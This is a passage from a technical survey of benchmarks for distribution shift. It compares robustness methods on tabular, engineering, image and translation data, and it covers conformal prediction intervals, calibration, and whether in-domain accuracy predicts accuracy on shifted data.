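Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the losses and either covariate or conditional shift. The result for conditional shift is inconclusive, though, because their measure compares a network's internal features on the two sets of inputs without using the shifted labels. It would therefore miss a change in how the same inputs relate to the target.

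### What accuracy hides when the class shares change

Some of the relation between label shift and lost accuracy follows directly from the change in label frequencies. On the blood-lead task, a model that always predicts that a child does not have a high lead level is right for 97.1% of in-domain children and 92.0% of shifted ones. All twelve methods tested on this task have exactly these two accuracies, so the 5.1-point loss reflects only the difference in how common high lead levels are in the two groups.

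The home-equity task shows how this can mislead a lender. Always predicting that the borrower will keep up with payments gives 74.5% accuracy in-domain and 43.1% on shifted data, and eight of the twelve methods have exactly those scores. CatBoost scored slightly lower in-domain, at 72.7%, but far higher on the shifted applicants, at 58.2%. A lender who chose by in-domain accuracy would have picked one of the methods that score no better than a constant answer. (The in-domain test set has only 278 records, too few to establish the small difference there.)

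A model that gives every child a 3% risk of high lead has the same accuracy as one that gives some children 1% and others 30%, because both predict "no" for every child. The second model could be much more useful for deciding whom to test. The Brier score would distinguish them, and comparing the average predicted risk among poorer households with the actual 8% would show whether a model underestimates risk in this new group.

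### Did methods designed for robustness help?

Gardner and colleagues report that methods designed for robustness reduced the accuracy lost under shift, but only by lowering in-domain accuracy. Their published averages seem to show this. The plain network lost 7.1 points on average, and the same kind of network lost 4.1 when trained with Group DRO, one of the methods that Kolesnikov tried on the weather data.

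But these averages cover different tasks. Group DRO and the six methods for generalising to new domains were impractical on the pupil task, because it has about 700 training schools. Their averages leave out this task, which has by far the largest loss, while the plain network's average includes it. Averaging the per-task results over the nine tasks that all the methods below completed gives a different picture:

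| Method | In-domain accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Plain network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |
| VREx | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 |

IRM looks for relations that hold in every training group, and VREx penalises differences between the groups' errors. None of the specialised methods in the table, including these two, reduced the loss. CatBoost, which has no special protection against shift, performed best on both kinds of data. Methods for handling label shift also failed to close the gap, and they often lowered both accuracies.

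In TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues tested two methods for handling shift over time, and again neither improved on the plain network overall. One was CORAL, with nine successive periods as the domains. The other retrains a network's last layer on the most recent 20% of the training rows.

### Adding calibration and intervals

Neither benchmark scores uncertainty in its main results. TableShift reports accuracy, while TabReD reports RMSE for numerical targets and AUC, which does not measure calibration, for yes-or-no targets.

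TabReD includes a small study of ensemble disagreement, which plots the spread of an ensemble's predictions over time beside its errors. On Homesite Insurance and Sberbank Housing, both rose over the test period. On HomeCredit Default, errors appeared to fall despite the shift, which Rubachev and colleagues attribute to less noise in the target. A falling share of defaults could have the same effect, since the plots use the error rate. Disagreement may therefore indicate that the data have changed without showing whether predictions have become worse. The plots also show averages for each date, so they don't test whether disagreement identifies the individual loans or insurance quotes that the ensemble gets wrong.

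Tabular foundation models have since become serious competitors to boosted trees. According to *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for them, early results suggest that they are better calibrated than classical ensembles, especially when data are scarce, but their behaviour under shift is not yet fully understood. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that, despite large-scale pretraining, every such model it tested did worse on shifted data, with drops between 0.003 and 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. These drops are modest compared with the largest in TableShift. As in TableShift, models that did better in-domain also tended to do better under shift.

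Two other papers from 2026 evaluate more than the accuracy of these models. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* measures the coverage and length of 90%, 95% and 99% prediction intervals built on TabPFN, on both in-domain and shifted data. It reports results for each dataset separately. *When to Trust a PFN* studies how to detect harmful shift, meaning shift that makes predictions worse. One of its 14 datasets is split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which the interest-rate and consumer-confidence features changed abruptly. This is a harsher test than the gradual drift in TabReD.

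The most practical evidence on label shift comes from medicine. In the simulations in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, even training on 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any model. After recalibration on 500 local records, every foundation model matched a corrected form of logistic regression that had been recalibrated the same way.

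A business can recalibrate its model only once it knows the outcomes. A delivery app knows within hours how long each order took, so it could recalibrate every day. In TableShift's home-equity task, a lender has to wait up to two years to learn whether a borrower fell 90 days behind. Until then, it lacks a complete set of outcomes for correcting its probabilities for new applicants.

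## Prediction intervals for engineering data under graded shift

An engineer may have to approve a concrete mix based on its predicted strength after a year, with test results from only the first 28 days. A 95% prediction interval should show how far the true strength could lie from the estimate, but the model has no data on older concrete. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods for constructing these intervals on seven public engineering datasets. Their tests range from a random split, through a shift in which training and deployment data still overlap, to a hard shift with no overlap or a new operating regime.

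In the closest earlier comparison, *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) tested interval methods on ten datasets, three of which Lawal and colleagues use again. Dewolf and colleagues used only random splits, 50 for each dataset. Coverage often strayed from the 90% target, and adding a conformal step brought it close. A random split makes the held-out and test records exchangeable, the one condition that conformal prediction needs. They expected this condition to hold at least approximately in most cases, but an engineer who extrapolates from young concrete to old can't assume it does.

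### Seven small datasets

The table shows what each dataset predicts and how Lawal and colleagues divide it for the hard shift.

| Dataset | Target | Rows | Training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | 1,030 | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | 768 | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | 9,568 | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
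| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | 308 | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Wear of a gas turbine's compressor | 11,934 | Ship speed up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of a jet engine | 45,351 | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide concentration | 7,344 | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

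Energy, Naval and C-MAPSS come from simulators, and the yacht data from towing-tank tests.

The study's small size limits what its results can show. Under hard shift, the yacht models train on 154 rows and are tested on 88 shifted ones. The conformal methods hold out a fifth of the training rows to set their interval widths. For the yacht data that is about 31 rows, not far above the 19 needed for a finite 95% interval. Even for the larger datasets, Lawal and colleagues cap training at 3,000 rows and testing at 2,000, so the results can't show how a network trained on millions of records would behave. Seven datasets are also too few to establish small differences between methods. Five repetitions with different random seeds show how much results vary within a dataset, but they reuse the same rows.

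### How each condition is built

Each dataset has a shift variable $v$, such as the concrete's age or the ship's speed. The **random split** uses only records on the training side of the threshold in the table, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

For the **overlapping shift**, Lawal and colleagues assign each record to the training side at random, with a probability that falls as $v$ rises:

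$$\Pr(\text{training side} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.5\,z(v)}},$$

where $z(v)$ is the number of standard deviations by which $v$ exceeds its mean. A record with average $v$ has a 50% chance of landing on the training side, a record one standard deviation above the mean 18%, and a record two above 5%. The remaining records form the shifted data. Both sides cover the full range of $v$, but high values are rare in training and common in the shifted data. Because the choice depends only on an input, this is pure covariate shift.

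Two datasets are exceptions to that rule. C-MAPSS has no single shift variable, so its training side consists of all engines from the compressor-fault file and a random 20% of the engines from the file that adds fan faults. In the air-quality data, $v$ is calendar time, which the model doesn't receive as an input.

The **hard shift** puts all data up to the threshold in training and all data beyond it in the shifted set. This makes every shifted prediction an extrapolation on five datasets. On C-MAPSS and the air-quality data, the inputs overlap and the shift is conditional.

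### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction counts all held-out errors equally. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, instead weight each error by how common its input is in deployment relative to training, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. In the overlapping shift this ratio is proportional to $e^{1.5z}$, so a record two standard deviations above the mean counts about 20 times as much as one at the mean.

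For a new input $x$, the held-out record $i$ gets the share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The method assigns the new input's own share of the weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, to an infinite error because the true error is not yet known. The 95th percentile of the weighted errors then sets the interval. If the new input's share exceeds 5%, which happens when $w(x)$ is more than one nineteenth of the held-out records' total weight, the finite errors carry less than 95% of the weight, so the interval becomes infinite and the method abstains.

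Suppose there are 100 held-out records, 90 with a weight of 0.1 and 10 with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 19. A new input with a weight of 1 has a share of exactly 5% and barely qualifies for a finite interval, which depends entirely on the largest held-out error. An input with a weight of 2 has a share of 9.5%, so the method abstains.

The **effective sample size** summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

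$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w(x_j)\right)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is about 33, so the 100 weighted records provide roughly as much information as 33 equally weighted ones. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains, for anomaly detection, that when this number is small, a few records carry most of the weight and the new input's share of the weight tends to rise.

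In practice, one has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs and use its odds, $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, as the weights. This requires a batch of deployment inputs but not their target values. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial covariate shift and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted values, intervals with the exact weights 90.8%, and intervals with estimated weights 91.0%. The data have only five input variables, which makes the weights easy to estimate.

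The coverage guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues requires that the relation between inputs and target stays the same, that training data could include every kind of deployment input, and that the ratio of deployment to training input densities is known. If this ratio is only estimated, *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on missing data, shows that guaranteed coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true deployment distributions.

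The coverage guarantee therefore depends on the test condition. Ordinary conformal prediction has its guarantee only under the random split. Weighted conformal prediction keeps a guarantee under overlapping shift, up to the error in its weights. Under extrapolation, $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the method should abstain. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage on a distribution unlike anything in the training data. Conditional shift also voids the guarantee, but the ratio can still look normal.

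### Coverage at a 95% target

The 12 methods include neural networks, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes, with and without a conformal step. The quantile methods predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the target directly. Conformal quantile regression starts from LightGBM's quantile band and adjusts it by an amount learned from held-out records. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with interval width expressed as a multiple of the target's range.

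| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Overlapping, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
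| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal (LightGBM) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

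The last row counts only inputs for which the method gives a finite interval. Its hard-shift figures cover only the four datasets where the method gave any finite intervals.

With a random split, the conformal methods work as intended, with coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. LightGBM's quantile bands have an average coverage of only 81%, which the conformal step raises to 96%.

Under overlapping shift, average coverage falls moderately, but most methods cover 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. Sampling noise probably accounts for about 2 points of this gap on test sets of this size, and the rest is a real weakness. On the concrete, yacht and naval data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and coverage is lowest in the band farthest from the training data. The gap is only about 4 points for weighted conformal prediction and for the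 conformal Gaussian process, whose intervals widen with distance from the training data.

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval cover between 40% and 75% of true values on average. Coverage depends more on the kind of shift than on the method. Averaged across these methods, it is 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods rank by Winkler score ($p = 0.63$), although with seven datasets only a large difference would show up.

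Intervals tended to lose more coverage where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. The typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant dataset, 14-fold on Naval and 70-fold on the yacht dataset. An engineer who obtains even a few true values after deployment can compare the model's errors on them with its errors on validation data. If the errors have grown, the intervals are probably too narrow or in the wrong place.

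### Why the intervals missed

Bondarenko used a toy example to argue that decision trees cannot extrapolate, and the same failure appears on a realistic problem in the energy data. Averaged over buildings, a quantile forest and conformal quantile regression both predict a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they learned at 25%, but the true average is 25.4. Their intervals also stay near the values learned in training, so tree-based methods cover only 2% to 4% of the shifted buildings. In the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, they cover none of the shifted records. A conformal step can't fix this because it is calibrated on held-out records inside the training range, where the intervals were in the right place.

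The deep ensemble continues the upward trend and predicts 24.5, but extrapolating a trend can also move predictions in the wrong direction. Across all seven datasets, the tree-based methods have the smallest errors under hard shift, at 18% to 19% of the target's range, compared with 36% for the deep ensemble and 39% for the quantile network. Trees miss for the reason Bondarenko gives, but that doesn't make networks the safer choice for extrapolation.

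Gaussian processes have higher coverage because their intervals are wide. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Far from the training data, the correlation with the training values vanishes, so the prediction returns to a default value and the interval widens to a default width set by the kernel. On the naval data, one common kernel gave full coverage with intervals twice the target's range, while other kernels gave 80% coverage with a width of 1.39.

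This widening depends on distance from the training data, which can be a poor guide to error. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of a classifier with one input. It does well on inputs far to either side of the boundary between the classes even if its training data lie close to the boundary, but it does badly near the boundary if its training data lie only at the extremes. On the air-quality data, where few inputs are unfamiliar but the sensor's response has changed, the Gaussian processes had the lowest coverage, 71% to 72%. Slavutsky and Blei propose a Bayesian network whose prior depends on the new inputs and which learns how covariate shift affects its predictions, but their method does not address conditional shift.

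Under hard shift, the members of a deep ensemble tend to disagree more where their errors are larger, and the median rank correlation between interval width and error is 0.65. The intervals are still too narrow, covering only 60% of targets. If the errors were normally distributed and every interval were too narrow by the same factor, the intervals would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach 95%. Recalibrating on a few shifted records with known targets might achieve this, but Lawal and colleagues did not test this or whether a correction learned on training data would carry over. For the tree-based quantile methods, the correlation is only 0.22 to 0.23, so rescaling would leave their widths almost as uninformative as before.

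### When weighted conformal prediction abstains

| Dataset | Effective sample size, overlapping | Abstains | Coverage | Effective sample size, hard | Abstains | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | none |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | none |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | none |
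| C-MAPSS | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under overlapping shift, the method rarely abstains when the effective sample size is above 120 and often abstains when it is below 40. Poorly estimated weights do not explain these abstentions, because on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues know the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of inputs with those weights and on 26% with estimated ones.

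These abstention rates partly reflect the small datasets. For a given shift, the effective sample size grows with the number of held-out records, so a company with a large log should see few abstentions under this kind of shift. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* suggests another remedy for anomaly detection, fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores instead of counting them. Whether this would give reliable intervals on engineering data is an open question.

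More training data of the same kind would not help under extrapolation. The method abstained on 98% of inputs in the five extrapolation datasets and 85% across all seven. The effective sample size is also a poorer warning under extrapolation, because it reflects only the held-out records and omits the weight of the new input. It was 86 on the naval data, even though the method abstained on every input there.

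Because it often abstains, weighted conformal prediction gave a correct finite interval for only about 14% of the shifted records over the seven datasets, compared with 56% for the unweighted version. Users of the unweighted version can't tell which of its intervals are correct, though. When the weighted version abstains, someone has to decide how to handle the record, for example by taking a measurement or adding a safety margin. The finite intervals it does give can also be wrong. On the concrete dataset, it gave them for about 8 records per run, and 67% contained the true value.

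Under overlapping shift, the weighted method covers 95% and the unweighted one 91% on the six datasets with the selection formula. This comparison also needs care because the weighted figure leaves out the inputs on which the method abstained, which are probably harder than average.

### An air-quality sensor's first winter

Weighting records by their inputs cannot correct a conditional shift. Suppose a gas sensor's reading of 100 meant 2 mg/m³ of carbon monoxide in autumn but means 3 mg/m³ in winter. Every held-out record with a reading near 100 dates from before the change, and the model predicts about 2 mg/m³ for these records with little error. Giving them more weight therefore narrows the prediction interval around 2 mg/m³, although the correct value is now 3 mg/m³.

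The air-quality data contain a real case of this. A device with five cheap sensors stood beside a certified analyser, and the models learned to predict the analyser's carbon monoxide readings from the sensor signals, temperature and humidity. The training data ended in November. From December, cold weather and ageing changed how the sensors responded, but no single input was outside its training range in more than 1.6% of the later hours.

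In one run that scored every hour after the change, the Gaussian process's intervals covered 69% to 74% of observations in each month from December to March, the deep ensemble's covered 77% to 84%, and those from conformal quantile regression covered 86% to 93%. On held-out hours from before December, the methods covered 93% to 97%. Coverage was low from the first weeks after the change and stayed low, which validation on the earlier months did not predict.

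Weighted conformal prediction covered 95% of the winter hours it answered and 97% of the answered C-MAPSS records. This result is good but not dependable, because the theory does not guarantee it. Barber and colleagues note that even the direction of the change in coverage is unknown in advance. Coverage falls if the target becomes noisier and rises if it becomes less noisy.

Correcting prediction intervals as the data shift requires new true values of the quantity being predicted. Barber and colleagues predicted the electricity transferred between two Australian states over two and a half years, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 85.2% of the time. Giving each record 1% less weight than the next one raised coverage to 89.0%. When the model was also fitted with more weight on recent records, coverage was 89.3% and the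 intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones.

Their theory also bounds the loss of coverage after a sudden change. With the same weights and independent records, the loss $k$ records after the change is at most $0.99^k$, which drops below 5 percentage points after about 300 records. For hourly readings, that means running the sensor beside a reference analyser for 12 or 13 days, and probably longer because readings from neighbouring hours are similar. The cheap sensor is meant to replace the analyser, so an operator would have to plan such periods in advance.

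### Rows from the same engine

Conformal intervals can also fail without any shift if the held-out records are not really new to the model. The C-MAPSS data have many rows per engine, one for each operating cycle. Lawal and colleagues normally hold out whole engines, but to measure this effect they repeated the test with rows held out at random, so the model had trained on other cycles of the same engines.

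On engines absent from both parts, split conformal coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and in the worst band of remaining life it fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals also narrowed from 66% to 50% of the target's range. The model predicts engines it has trained on better than new ones, so the held-out errors were too small and the intervals too narrow. The other conformal methods also lost coverage, some by only one or two percentage points.

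This leak, unlike the one in the icebreaker data, is between training and held-out records, so a test on new engines exposes it. Without such a test, an engineer would see only the narrower intervals and might prefer them. Even the correct intervals are of limited use because they are about 82 cycles wide, and the dataset caps remaining life at 125 cycles.

### Tuning on the wrong side of the shift

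Lawal and colleagues chose the model's settings using only the data they had, as a team must before deployment. They picked the settings with the best Winkler score on validation rows from the training side, then checked whether larger gains on those rows went with larger gains on the test data.

| Test data | Rank correlation of gains | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.33 | 59% of runs |
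| Overlapping shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning helped no more often than chance, but a single choice could change the results a lot. Choosing a kernel on training-side data made the conformal Gaussian process's Winkler score 60% better on the energy data and 419% worse on the naval data, where coverage fell from 100% to 54%. The kernel determines how the model behaves far from its data, and the validation rows include no points that far away. Weighting these rows by the density ratio doesn't help, because the ratio is infinite under extrapolation.

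Kolesnikov saw a milder version of this problem when choosing settings for the weather data. The Shifts datasets include shifted development data for such choices, but an engineer with no concrete older than 28 days has no such data. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or architectures when extrapolation is likely, and suggest preferring those whose extrapolation agrees with known physics. But the gain from using physics may be modest, as it was in Hammoudeh's model of the cargo ship.

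## What the benchmarks have in common and where they differ

The eight tasks all test models on data that differ from their training data, and the table compares how they do it. "Mixed" shift means that the inputs changed and their relation to the target may have changed too.

| Task | Data source | Size | Shift | Split by | Uncertainty scored | Test data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement clicks | Criteo's log | 37 million records | Artificial, conditional | Degree of corruption | Yes | No |
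| Weather | Yandex's weather service | 10 million rows | Natural, mixed | Time and climate | Yes | During the 2021 competition |
| Translation | News, parliamentary records, Reddit | 62 million training pairs | Natural, mixed | Type of text | Yes | During the 2021 competition |
| Vehicle motion | Yandex's self-driving cars | 600,000 scenes | Natural, mixed | Place and precipitation | Yes | During the 2021 competition |
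| Ship power | One bulk carrier | 596,000 records | Natural, mixed | Time and wind | Yes | Restricted, at least until 2025 |
| Brain scans | Six clinical sites | 172 scans | Natural, mixed | Site | Yes | Lausanne scans only |
| Business tables | Kaggle and one technology company | Eight tables of 20,000 to 605,000 rows | Natural, mixed | Time | Only in a side study | No |
| Engineering regression | Seven public datasets | 308 to 45,351 rows each | Covariate in five, conditional in two | Mostly an operating condition | Yes | No |

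The sizes of these datasets are a misleading guide to how a model will cope with a new shift. The ship log's 596,000 records all come from one ship, and all 74 hidden brain scans come from Lausanne. More records from the same source make the score for that shift more precise, but they provide no evidence about other ships or hospitals.

### Domain labels in WILDS and Shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is designed differently from Shifts. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from five hospitals, animal photographs from 323 camera traps, satellite images and online comments. Each record has a domain label, such as the hospital or the camera, which training methods may use.

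Koh and colleagues argue that no model can generalise to arbitrary shifts, so a benchmark has to provide information about the shift that methods can learn from. For example, if slides are labelled by hospital, a method can look for signs of a tumour that hold across all the hospitals. Malinin and colleagues instead assume that nobody knows in advance whether or how the data will shift. Their Shifts data record climate and city, but only for analysing the results. The first assumption is more realistic for medical imaging, where a hospital knows which scanner produced an image, and the second for translation, where nobody labels a sentence as slang before submitting it.

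At test time, WILDS gives a model either the input alone or the input with its domain label, depending on the application. In the task of detecting toxic comments, for example, the model does not receive the demographic label. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin et al.) therefore overstates what WILDS requires when it objects that WILDS assumes a domain label at test time as well as in training. Shifts also provides some information about the shift, since both benchmarks include shifted development data for choosing a model's settings.

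The table shows how three methods that use the labels scored on four of the WILDS datasets. The scores are accuracies in percent, except on the animal dataset, where they are macro-averaged F1.

| Dataset | In-domain | Shifted, ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
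| Land use, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

(For the comments, the in-domain figure is the average over all groups.)

The labels helped substantially only on the comments, where the test groups also occur in the training data and the labels identify the minority. This lets Group DRO give that minority more weight. CORAL and IRM improved results there only because the team's implementation sampled minority comments more often. The labels helped little or not at all for new hospitals and cameras, on the weather data, or in TableShift. The Shifts entrants, who could not use the labels to build their models, have therefore probably lost little accuracy so far.

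The two benchmarks differ more in what they score. Koh and colleagues score only the predictions, although researchers could use their data to test uncertainty. But they measure more carefully how much of a drop is due to the shift. For four datasets, they also trained models partly on the shifted distribution and evaluated them on the same test data. The land-use row is one of these comparisons, so harder images can't explain its gap of 16 points. The Shifts translation results have no such control.

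Both teams looked for shifts that do harm, so neither benchmark shows how harmful a typical shift is. Koh and colleagues tested models on recognising which kinds of object appear in pictures from the driving dataset BDD100K, found no substantial drop in performance in new places or weather, and left the dataset out. But predicting where vehicles will go became much harder in Yandex's new cities, so a change of location can matter for one driving task and hardly at all for another.

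### Does in-domain accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that for many image datasets, a model's in-domain accuracy nearly determines its accuracy on shifted data, so a separate robustness test adds little when choosing the most accurate model. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to transformers, and measured each one's accuracy on in-domain and shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

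When models' accuracy on shifted data was plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lay close to a straight line. R² was 0.984 for 162 models on the WILDS satellite images and at least 0.995 on two re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Accuracy was generally lower on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount.

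Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

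$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes, leaving a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, models with in-domain accuracies of 90% and 95% have shifted accuracies of about 81.5% and 87.5%.

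The derivation also indicates when the line should fail, for example when the shift changes how the inputs vary together. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, it was 0.93. On the tissue slides they found no line, and models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

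Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where models that did better in-domain did worse on shifted data. They warn that in such cases, selecting models by in-domain performance will miss the most robust ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce this inverse relation. Presumably the model uses the nuisance features to fit the noise, then fails when those features shift. Industrial tables often have both noisy measurements and hundreds of features of doubtful relevance.

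The industrial results are also mixed. In-domain and shifted accuracy were closely correlated in TableShift, but on the icebreaker data, random-split scores did not predict performance on later records well. A high R² also partly reflects how widely the models vary, from poor to excellent. When a team is choosing between two good models, small deviations from the trend line determine which does better, as with CatBoost and FT-Transformer on the weather data.

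Finding the line normally requires labelled shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to predict shifted accuracy without those labels, using how often pairs of models agree. The method still relies on a linear trend, so it is unreliable where there is none.

A model that copes well with one shift may not cope well with another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests this for language models by correlating their scores on shifted test sets after removing the effect of in-domain performance. Without this correction, the correlation would mostly reflect that better models do better everywhere. The same correction on the Shifts tasks would show whether unusual robustness to one shift carries over to others.

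### Calibration under shift

Accuracy alone does not determine calibration, since temperature scaling changes calibration without changing accuracy. In-domain calibration does not reliably predict calibration under shift either, as seen on the corrupted click data.

Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve both under shift. But equally accurate models can differ greatly in calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained satellite-image models under increasing cloud cover. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with comparable accuracy.

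Corrections that help under mild shift may do harm under severe shift. For one of the satellite models, ensembling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.026 at the third level of cloud cover but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The scores can also disagree, since temperature scaling still improved that model's negative log-likelihood at levels where it worsened ECE. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports a similar pattern for photographs, where corrections fitted after training helped newer models on in-domain and mildly corrupted images but sometimes worsened their calibration under severe shift. A benchmark therefore needs to score calibration directly and at more than one severity.

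### One partition and several changes at once

Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do well on any fixed benchmark by luck and still fail in deployment. Their ship results show how much can depend on the choice of test data. They compared ensembles of three kinds of neural network with an ensemble of DeepSea's proprietary symbolic models, using synthetic power values throughout.

| Ensemble | RMSE, canonical shifted data (kW) | RMSE, evenly sampled conditions (kW) |
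|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,099 | 1,427 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,111 | 1,498 |
| Variational networks | 1,104 | 1,446 |
| Symbolic models | 1,133 | 1,204 |

The symbolic models have the largest error on the canonical shifted data and by far the smallest when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Someone who looked at only one column could easily choose the wrong model for the other conditions. Researchers can repartition the weather and motion data with the Shifts team's tools, but they can then no longer compare their results with published ones.

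Changing several things at once makes it hard to tell what caused an error, but it can reveal errors that testing each change separately would miss. On the WILDS satellite images, for example, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years. Evaluators need combined tests to estimate the error in use and separate ones, like those in ControlledShifts, to find its cause.

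### Ageing data and leaked test sets

A fixed dataset only tests shift within the period it covers. In the WILDS satellite data, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, so a model trained only on the official data is tested on images newer than any it has seen. A recently pretrained model may well have learned from images taken after 2018, and a good score would no longer show that it can handle next year's images.

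Recorded data also cannot change in response to the model, so none of the eight tasks tests feedback loops. Koh and colleagues exclude these loops from WILDS and mention recommendation systems and fraud detection as examples. Advertising has the same problem, because a click predictor affects which advertisements a company buys and therefore what its next log contains.

When test data is public, as in the translation task, a pretrained model could score highly because it is robust, because it was pretrained on similar data, or because it memorised the answers. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data may contain information about the shift. If it does, $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are no longer independent in their derivation, and the model can lie above the line.

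The effect of pretraining varies across datasets. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on the satellite images, the models were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the usual line. On the animal photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line. They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost less accuracy on the re-collected images than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the original dataset, and part from the new images being harder.

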